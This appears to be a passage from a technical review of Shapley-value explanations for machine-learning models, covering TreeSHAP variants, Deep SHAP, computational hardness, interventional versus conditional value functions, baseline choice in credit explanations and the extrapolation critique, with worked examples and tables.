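This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent, and its value function is in general neither the conditional nor the interventional one. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which distribution of features it assumed, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution can differ between two trees that give identical outputs. Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The model still outputs 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 32, so there are 48 points to divide.

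| Rule for absent features | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 12 | 36 |
| Interventional | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 24 | 24 |

The reversals that Lundberg and Lee criticised in the Saabas method can therefore return. For example, an update might add 10 points for every patient with a cough and produce a tree that splits first on fever instead of cough. Cough's path-dependent share then falls from 36 to 15.5, although the model relies on it more. The consistency axiom still holds formally because the value function changed along with the tree, but that would do little to reassure a user comparing the two models.

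The 2019 software, TreeExplainer, used the path-dependent version by default and offered an interventional one as an option. The interventional version needs a set of background records. For each record, it finds which mixtures of the record and the input would reach each leaf. A mixture reaches a leaf only if it uses the input's value for every feature where only the input fits the path, and the record's value for every feature where only the record fits. Each leaf is therefore a simple game whose Shapley values have a formula. The running time grows with the number of background records, but the result doesn't depend on the order of the splits, as it does in the path-dependent version.

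### Deep SHAP: one layer at a time

Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for neural networks, breaks a network into components simple enough to have known Shapley values, such as a linear layer or a function that returns the largest of its inputs. For each component, it divides each input's Shapley value by the difference between that input and its reference value, which gives a multiplier, a kind of average slope. It then combines the multipliers from the output back to the features, much as the chain rule combines derivatives. This takes roughly one backward pass through the network. By comparison, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for KernelSHAP in an experiment on images of handwritten digits.

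In exchange for this speed, the method may not satisfy symmetry, as the previous section showed for a network that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$. Each multiplication gives both of its inputs a multiplier of 1/2, so the chain rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ shares of 1/4 each and $x_3$ a share of 1/2, instead of 1/3 each.

Deep SHAP gives the same wrong answer as averaging over only the four of the six orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ arrive consecutively. The second multiplication treats $x_1 x_2$ as a single player, so $x_3$ cannot arrive between the two.

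### How hard exact computation is

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. In that setting, other models have a polynomial-time algorithm like TreeSHAP only if their average output can be computed in polynomial time. One direction of the proof follows from efficiency, since the prediction minus the sum of the shares is the average output. For the other direction, they recover the total worth of all coalitions of each size, which is all that the Shapley formula needs. They shift the probabilities of the features by an adjustable amount $z$. The average output, times a known factor, is then a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are those totals, so they can solve for the totals by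 computing the average at $n+1$ values of $z$.

A model's average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The hardness result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability. The model's log-odds are linear in the features, so an analyst explaining the log-odds instead can use the simple formula for linear models.

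Van den Broeck and colleagues also showed that computing conditional Shapley values is #P-hard when the feature distribution is simply the observed dataset. TreeSHAP therefore cannot be modified to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless, contrary to widespread belief, #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

The interventional and baseline rules are easier to compute than the conditional rule for some models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found polynomial-time algorithms for both on linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that output a number. The algorithms also work on data from hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states link the features. For the same regression and tree models, conditional values are NP-hard to compute from a dataset, so people who use them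 have to approximate. For neural networks and for tree ensembles that output a class by voting, even the baseline rule is hard to compute.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

A hardness result describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on interventional and baseline Shapley values. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, sorts coalitions into groups, for example those that contain a certain feature and those that don't. Techniques from neural-network verification then give bounds on $v(S)$ that hold for every coalition in a group. The total Shapley weight of each group has a simple formula, so the group bounds can be combined into bounds on the Shapley values. If these are too wide, VeriSHAP splits the groups further. It can stop early on a group if the network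 is linear or constant there.

On networks trained on tabular data, VeriSHAP found exact Shapley values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, which took about five minutes. An optimised program that lists every coalition was faster for up to $2^{20}$ coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. For a digit classifier with an $8\times8$ grid of image patches as players, VeriSHAP found exact values in 34 seconds despite $2^{64}$ coalitions, because many coalitions had the same worth.

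On its largest tabular dataset, which has 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound each share to within 10% of the network's output, and it didn't reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. If 60 features divide a total of about the same size as the output, many of their shares will be smaller than the 10% margin of error, so the bounds may not even show whether those shares are positive or negative. On three other datasets, all with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds.

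Exact values are also useful for checking estimators, which researchers had mostly tested on very small networks or on trees. Boetius and colleagues confirmed on larger problems that a newer regression method, LeverageSHAP, is more accurate than KernelSHAP. Another estimator, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and poorly on others.

### Confidence intervals for average importance

Analysts often rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. This is straightforward if the aim is to describe one particular model. Many analysts instead want to know how the features relate to the outcome in the population, and the model only estimates that relationship, with some error. If a model understates the effect of income by 10% for everyone, its average absolute SHAP value for income will also be 10% too low, and averaging over more people won't correct this.

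Whitehouse and colleagues show that the naive average gives valid confidence intervals only if the model's error shrinks faster than is realistically possible. They add correction terms that cancel the main effect of that error, and average over pairs of records, one as the input to explain and the other as background. This works directly for the average squared SHAP value. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. The resulting intervals are approximately correct in large samples.

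The theory assumes that any mixture of two records could occur in the population. The fraud example violates this assumption because its records contain no small foreign payments. When features are strongly dependent, an analyst should check the assumption before trusting the intervals.

### Players in language and multimodal models

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and each coalition requires a new run of a large model. Researchers therefore usually choose fewer, larger players. They also need to turn the model's response into a number and decide how to remove a player.

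In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each whole video frame and each whole word as a player. To remove a frame, they set its pixels to zero, and to remove a word, they replaced it with whitespace. The payoff was the model's score for an answer letter. The models took between 10 and 180 frames as input. Even with sampling, the computation required limited the study to 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

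For all but one of the models, the video consistently received less than an equal share of the total credit, measured by absolute Shapley values and divided among the video, the question and the answer options. Individual frames also received less credit than individual words, but this result is harder to interpret because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. When many frames contain the same information, each one adds little to a coalition that already has the others, even if the model relies heavily on the video.

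Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are few enough players. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a language model to score the risk disclosures in companies' financial filings and treats the risk headings as players. Filings contain five such headings on average, and five headings form only $2^5 = 32$ coalitions. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) treats clarifications of a prompt as players and runs the model on every combination of them. It puts the clarifications at the end of the prompt, so the long beginning is the same in every run.

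*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) is a large-scale example, with 100 adjectives as players. It applied KernelSHAP to 285 questions, with 200 coalitions for each. Including follow-up experiments, the study took about 1,425,000 runs across five models. Since 200 coalitions is only two per adjective, the estimates for any single question must be rough. The paper's main conclusions concern adjectives with large effects across many questions, which are much easier to detect.

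### Interactions and proxy models

A single share per player hides which players work together. Lundberg, Erion and Lee addressed this with SHAP interaction values, which are based on how much two features add jointly beyond what they add separately:

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

SHAP interaction values measure how much one feature's contribution changes when the other is present. They average this change over coalitions $S$ that contain neither feature and split the result equally between the two. In the original fever and cough example, with patients spread evenly, the empty coalition is worth 20, each symptom alone 40 and both together 80. The interaction is $80-40-40+20=20$, so each symptom gets 10 from it. The remaining 20 of each symptom's 30 points is its main effect.

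Interactions matter when a model compares text with images, as CLIP does when it scores how well a caption matches a picture. The word "dog" and the part of the image that shows a dog may each add little to the score without the other. Estimating all the pairwise interactions directly takes a great many model runs, since 60 players form 1,770 pairs.

Proxy models reduce the number of times the original model must be run. *ProxySPEX* (2025) runs a language model on random subsets of the input, then trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict its output based on which parts of the input were present. The trees take little compute to run and are easy to analyse. Their predictions can be written as a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of parts, and about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full sum.

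This approach explains the proxy, which may differ from the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which corrects for the difference. By additivity, the interactions in the real game $v$ are those in the proxy game $\hat v$ plus those in the leftover game $v-\hat v$. ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly with a fast tree algorithm and estimates the second, which is small if the proxy is good, from the runs it has already made.

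Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was generally more accurate than ProxySPEX and the best regression method. Some of the tabular tests favoured it because the model being explained was itself an ensemble of trees, but it was also generally more accurate on language, image and graph models. The correction is not always worthwhile, because its random error grows quickly with the number of players and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of model runs is very large. Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features.

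Thies and colleagues also tested ProxySHAP on 200 image-caption pairs with CLIP, where image patches and text tokens made up 60 to 72 players. They estimated Banzhaf interactions, which weight all coalitions equally, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs. Exact interactions could not be computed for games this large, so they judged the explanations by how CLIP's score changed as they added or removed the players ranked most important. The uncorrected version gave the best results for its running time, while the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

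## The view that absent features should be replaced independently of the rest

Lundberg and Lee treated the interventional rule as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, and other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional values more closely. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this work was a mistake because the interventional rule was the right definition. In their view, an explanation should describe the model, the function that turns inputs into outputs, and leave out the relationships among features in the data.

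### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues use an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal, as if a dataset had recorded the same fact in two columns. The model uses only the first feature: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

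| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the empty coalition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worth of $x_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of $x_2$ alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worth of both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two rules differ only in the value they assign to $x_2$ alone. Under the interventional rule, fixing $x_2$ at 1 leaves $x_1$ random, so the average output stays at 1/2. Under the conditional rule, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the output is 1. So $x_2$ then contributes 1/2 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, for an average of 1/4.

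This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$. Although $f$ ignores $x_2$, $x_2$ changes the conditional $v$, so the axiom does not require its share to be zero. A nonzero conditional share is therefore no evidence that the model uses a feature.

Such a share could seriously mislead an auditor. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that screens applicants for a moving company. It recommends every man and no women, and ignores how well anyone lifts. Of the applicants, 90% are men and half are good lifters, all of whom are men. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.1 above average. The conditional rule gives 0.05 each to being male and to lifting well, as if the system weighed the two equally. The interventional rule gives the whole 0.1 to being male.

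### Setting an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues support their choice with a distinction from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value. Suppose three features have a common cause, and an outcome $Y$ depends on all three. Observing that $X_1=x_1$ also tells us something about $X_2$ and $X_3$. If someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ by hand, the other two features keep their usual distribution. Pearl writes this action with a "do" operator, and the average outcome after it is

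$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)] = \int E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

The formula uses $p(x_2,x_3)$, the unconditional joint distribution of the other features. Replacing it with $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ would give the average outcome among cases where $X_1=x_1$, which mixes the influence of $X_1$ with that of the features associated with it.

To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues separate the real attributes of a person from the numbers that someone enters into the program. An applicant's real income may affect the applicant's debt. But a clerk who types a different number into the income field leaves the debt field unchanged. Inside the program, the inputs cause the output and do not cause each other. The analyst therefore needs no theory of how income and debt interact in the world, and the effect of setting the inputs in $S$ is

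$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The argument also supports drawing all absent features from the same background record, since setting the present features does not change the dependences among the absent ones. Datta, Sen and Zick's Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature separately, but Janzing and colleagues still say it contains all their ideas, at least implicitly.

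An interventional share describes how the program's output depends on its input fields, so applicants can't use it to predict what would happen if they earned more. A higher income might also reduce their debt, and the share for income leaves that effect out.

The causal identity is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that $v(S)$ should be the result of an intervention. Someone might instead read $v(S)$ as the best guess of the output given only the features in $S$. The best guess uses correlations, so on this reading conditioning is correct and $x_2$ should get its 1/4. The case for the interventional rule depends on the premise that attributions should measure what the inputs do inside the model.

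### What conditioning means in causal terms

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, accepts that premise and uses it to attack the conditional rule directly. He considers a linear model $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional share of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right)$$

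If the model doesn't use the first feature, $\beta_1$ is 0 and that feature's share is $\frac{\rho}{2}\beta_2x_1$. With a correlation of 0.5, a coefficient of 4 on the second feature and $x_1=1$, that share is 1. It is zero only if the features are uncorrelated, the second coefficient is zero, or $x_1$ is at its average.

Rozenfeld traces this credit to two incompatible causal assumptions. Some researchers have proposed Shapley values that use causal knowledge by adding each cause before its effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, only the order $x_1,x_2$ counts, and if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, only the reverse order counts. With two features, the ordinary conditional Shapley value is the average of the values from these two orders. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats every correlation in the data as causation in both directions.

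The objection works against anyone who reads conditional shares as causal effects. It is weaker against someone who wants to know which features are informative about the output, since correlated features are informative about each other. Rozenfeld would reply that explaining a prediction means finding out how the model produced it, which is a causal question.

He concedes that the interventional rule also has a problem, because it may evaluate the model on people who cannot exist, such as a child with a driving licence. He considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, while his opponents consider it a reason to reject the rule.

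### Experiments on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically on linear models, where they thought the correct answer was obvious. They took each feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

Their first tests used simulated, correlated Gaussian data, first with 3 features, one of which the model did not use, and then with 10, three of which it did not use. Another test used smartphone recordings of people's movements, with 10,299 records and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three. In all the tests, the interventional values came closer to the benchmark, and they were especially accurate for features with a coefficient of zero.

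This result was guaranteed, because for a linear model the benchmark is the interventional Shapley value, so the two could differ only through sampling error. The experiments do show how much conditional values can differ from what most people would infer from a linear model's coefficients. But they are not evidence against the view that a feature with a zero coefficient may deserve credit, which Grömping held for a predictor that might influence the outcome through another one.

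The causal argument nevertheless influenced the SHAP software. On GitHub, a co-author of the original SHAP paper wrote that SHAP used the interventional method by default, and pointed readers to Janzing and colleagues' paper. SHAP's documentation now describes this option for trees as following the rules of causal inference. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP also default to the interventional method.

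Researchers still disagree about which value function is the usual choice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional one the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard.

### Many Shapley values for one prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi criticised the conditional rule without using causal theory. They listed the ways researchers had applied Shapley's formula to a single prediction: retraining the model, conditioning on several feature distributions, and replacing features with baseline values. These methods give different numbers, yet researchers had defended many of them by citing the same uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the theorem gave no reason to prefer any one of them.

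They then examined what happens when an analyst conditions on the training data itself. In one example, the model outputs $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$.

| Share of records | $x$ | $y$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features for the input (5,5). Every record with $x=5$ also has $y=5$, so either feature alone is enough to infer an output of 25. Each feature therefore gets 11.25. The interventional rule would give all 22.5 to $y$.

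Continuous data make the problem worse. Suppose no other record shares any of the input's values, which is common when the features are precise measurements. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves only the input's own record, so every non-empty coalition has the value $f(x)$. In each order, the first feature receives all the credit and the others receive none. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature an equal share, regardless of how the model uses it.

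Sundararajan and Najmi observed these effects in real data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features per patient. They fitted a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, yet the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven features, which included age and sex. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical shares, because no two patients had exactly the same values any more.

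One remedy is to average over patients whose values are close to the input's instead of requiring an exact match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. They found that the shares changed with the width, and they saw no clear way to choose it.

Of these two findings, the credit given to unused features counts more against the conditional rule, because it remains even when the analyst knows the distribution perfectly, as in Janzing and colleagues' example of two identical columns. The equal shares come from treating a finite dataset as the exact distribution, and a smooth statistical model of the features would avoid them.

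### A disputed failure of additivity

Sundararajan and Najmi also claimed that conditional shares violate linearity. They added a second model, which outputs $x$, to the one that outputs $y^2$. For the input (5,5), the combined model outputs 30 and its average output is about 3.5, so each feature gets 13.25. But $y$ gets 22.5 in the first model and nothing in the second, so linearity would give it 22.5 in the combined model.

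The mismatch arises because they changed the set of players. They treated the first model as having only the feature $y$ and the second as having only $x$, while the combined model has both. If both features are players throughout, each gets 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which is half of the 4 to be divided. Each feature's total is then 13.25, as linearity requires.

Their example still reveals a weakness in the conditional rule, which is that the shares it assigns depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Including $x$ cuts the credit of $y$ from 22.5 to 11.25, even though the model does not use $x$. Under the interventional rule, adding or dropping an unused feature does not change any other feature's share.

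Another of their examples concerns the direction of a feature's effect. The model is $100x+y$, and the data consist of three equally common records, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Raising $y$ always raises the output. The conditional share of $y$, however, is about 16.1 for the input (1,0) and about −7.9 for (1,1), so raising $y$ appears to lower the prediction substantially. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only together with $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output. The interventional shares of $y$ are −2/3 and 1/3, and their difference of 1 equals the change in the output when $y$ goes from 0 to 1.

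### Baseline Shapley and its own theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative is Baseline Shapley, which uses the baseline value function with a fixed reference input $b$. To justify it, they state the axioms as conditions on the model $f$ instead of the game $v$. Dummy then means that a feature the model ignores gets zero, which is what users of attributions usually expect it to mean. Efficiency and linearity keep their familiar form, and three more conditions complete the list:

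- Symmetry: if the model treats two features interchangeably, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal shares.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the shares unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its share.

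Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi leave efficiency out of their final statement, but the theorem they build on includes it. Efficiency is necessary because a method that always gives every feature zero would satisfy the other five conditions.

The proof turns attribution into the problem of dividing a joint cost among people with different demands, which economists had already solved. It first uses scale invariance to shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. It then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, by adding a steep enough linear function and subtracting it again. Linearity allows each function to be treated separately as a cost-sharing problem, for which Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin had proved in 1999 that only one method meets the conditions.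 The proof assumes bounded derivatives, so as it stands it doesn't cover decision trees, whose outputs jump at each split.

The symmetry condition becomes controversial when an analyst averages over many baselines. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of records and the second in 10%. For the input (2,2), the interventional shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues think the unequal split is sensible, because the explanation concerns a departure from the average and the second feature is much further from its average than the first is from its average.

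### Integrated Gradients, a rival with the same baseline

Fixing the baseline still doesn't settle how to move from it to the input. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single jump. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, changes all the features together in a straight line and accumulates each one's effect along the way:

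$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients also derives from the Shapley value. If an analyst divides each feature's change into small steps and treats each step as a player, each feature's total Shapley share approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution as the steps shrink. The method needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used on tree models.

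Sundararajan and Najmi compare Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients on $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (5,1). The output rises from 0 to 216. In Baseline Shapley, $x_1$ adds 125 if it is changed from its baseline value first and 215 if it is changed second, so it gets the average, 170, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 46. In Integrated Gradients, the two features always have the same slope, which averages 36 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Multiplying this average by each feature's distance from its baseline value gives 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$.

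The second answer divides the output in the ratio 5 to 1, the same as the inputs. It satisfies a condition called proportionality, which says that when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the shares should be proportional to the feature values. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity in the list of axioms, Integrated Gradients becomes the unique method that satisfies them. Both answers therefore have a uniqueness theorem, and a researcher must decide which of the two conditions matters more.

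Sundararajan and Najmi found the result of Integrated Gradients a little more principled in this example. They also noted that, with a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients feeds the model dimmer versions of the original picture, while Baseline Shapley feeds it pictures with some pixels blacked out, which are less realistic.

### Different baselines, different answers

The baseline affects the shares even in simple models. For $f=x_1x_2$ and the input (1,1), a baseline of (0,0) gives each feature 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With a baseline of (0,1), the second feature already has its final value, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Sarpong and Commey use a baseline of (1,0), which swaps these two shares, to argue that methods can give different results without any of them being wrong.

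For images or text, an analyst might use a black image or an empty string as a neutral reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference, and that the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an explanation. Zero may not be a possible value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical systems, recommends the mean instead of zero for quantities such as density and permeability.

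A common response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions of this for Integrated Gradients, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the data. For Shapley values, averaging over whole records from the data gives the interventional rule. Merrick and Taly use additivity to prove that a feature's interventional share is the average of the shares it gets with each background record as the baseline.

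The hiring example shows how the average comes about. A second model recommends only men who lift well, and the applicant is again such a man.

| Reference applicant | Proportion of records | Share for being male | Share for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, weak lifter | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man, weak lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model requires both attributes, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex because 90% of applicants are men, so in most comparisons the reference applicant has the same sex. If Merrick and Taly draw sex and lifting separately, as Quantitative Input Influence does, sex gets 0.075 and lifting gets 0.475. If they draw references evenly from all four possible combinations, each gets 0.375. All three methods give zero to a feature that the model ignores, so that requirement doesn't help choose among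 them.

### Baselines as contrasts

Merrick and Taly think the dependence on a baseline is useful, because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They cite psychological research which found that people explain surprising outcomes by contrasting them with normal ones. A student who got a B+ probably wants to know how the essay differed from those that got an A−, rather than from every essay in the class. On this view, the analyst should first state the contrast and then choose references that match it.

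They tried this on a model of loan defaults from the Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave a high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, too high for approval under a threshold that accepted 15% of applications. They compared the borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
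| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Sampling error can't explain the differences, since the confidence intervals were at most ±0.0007. The main reason for the rejection was the same in both comparisons, but debt, credit score and income appeared irrelevant in the first and counted against the borrower in the second. A rejected applicant would probably find the second comparison more useful.

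Irrelevant references can distort an explanation much more. In a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly drew each feature's reference values evenly from its whole range. Nearly all the credit, −0.79, went to capital gains, although the person had none, like over 90% of the people in the data. Almost every artificial reference had some capital gains, so the person looked unusual for lacking them.

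An average over relevant references can also hide large shares of opposite sign. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 in a prediction of 210. But when they looked at the references one at a time, the hour had the largest share in absolute terms in over 60% of cases. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. They recommend checking the spread of the shares, or grouping references that give similar explanations, before relying on the average.

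### Choosing a reference for a rejected applicant

When lenders must tell applicants why they were turned down, the obvious comparison is with someone who was approved. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses Baseline Shapley to make this comparison. In one example, the lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%, and the reference is an applicant at the 75th percentile on every predictor. For one rejected applicant, the main reasons were credit age and, to a much lesser extent, the number of credit inquiries. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar procedure that groups related features into factors and reports the factors with the largest contributions.

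"Compared with an approved applicant" still allows many possible references. An applicant at the 75th percentile on every feature may not resemble any real person. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead uses real applicants whose scores were high enough to pass, and tries two ways of selecting them. It acknowledges that neither follows from Shapley's rule. It also warns that a large share for a group of features may not identify the reason to report. For example, a bad result for revolving credit could mean high use of available credit, a high balance or a low limit.

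Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get a share of zero, and the explanation concentrates on what the applicant can change. But the same choice could conceal discrimination. In the hiring system that recommends every man and no women, comparing one man with another gives being male a share of zero, even though the model uses nothing else. A share of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, even under the baseline and interventional rules, which always give unused features zero. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs references that differ from the applicant in the relevant attribute.

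Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the baseline and the value function as part of a ten-item checklist. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct attribution. *OperatorSHAP* gives the same advice because attributions from different baselines may not be correlated.

For interventional values, analysts should also report how they chose the background records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a random sample approximates the Shapley values for the full training data, while cluster averages, which some analysts use to save time, define a different distribution and therefore give different Shapley values.

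## The view that explanations should stay within realistic data

Rozenfeld regarded impossible inputs, such as a child with a driving licence, as a practical nuisance. Other researchers think such inputs undermine the interventional rule altogether. Training fits a model to real records but hardly constrains its outputs for inputs unlike them, so two models can agree on every realistic input and differ greatly on impossible ones. On this view, the explanation of a real person's prediction shouldn't depend on the model's outputs for people who can't exist, and absent features should take values that fit the present ones, as under the conditional rule.

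### Replacing an engineered feature

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three features. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The third is an engineered feature, $x_3=x_1x_2$. To find the interventional worth of $\{x_1,x_2\}$, we keep those two values from the input and take $x_3$ from another record. If the input is (2, 1, 2) and the other record is (−1, 0.5, −0.5), the mixture is (2, 1, −0.5), which violates the equation because 2 × 1 is not −0.5. Almost every other record would also violate it, since the equation holds only if that record's $x_3$ is exactly 2.

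Three made-up models show how much this can matter. The first outputs $x_3$, the second outputs $x_1x_2$, and the third outputs $101x_3-100x_1x_2$. Every possible input has $x_3=x_1x_2$, so all three give the same output and no test on real data could tell them apart. For the input (2, 1, 2), all three models output 2, and their average output is 0.

| Model | Rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ |
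|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | Interventional | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Interventional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $101x_3-100x_1x_2$ | Interventional | −100 | −100 | 202 |
| All three | Conditional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The conditional shares are the same for all three models because they depend only on outputs for possible inputs. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this a general argument for the conditional rule. Whenever the features obey an exact constraint, such as $x_3-x_1x_2=0$, adding any multiple of the left-hand side to a model leaves its predictions for possible inputs unchanged but can change its interventional shares.

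Someone who wants to know how the program works could answer that the three models are different programs. The conditional shares don't show the coefficients of 101 and −100, which an engineer would probably want to know about because a small error in computing $x_3$ would have a huge effect on the output.

### Forced extrapolation

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied what flexible models do on such inputs. They mainly criticized permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. Like the interventional rule, it combines values from different records. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

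In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All features had the same spread, so the size of a feature's coefficient gave its correct rank. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 records.

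When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the features with a coefficient of 1 a correlation of 0.9. For the random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear regressions, because a straight line continues unchanged where there are no data. The error therefore requires both dependent features and a flexible model, a very common combination.

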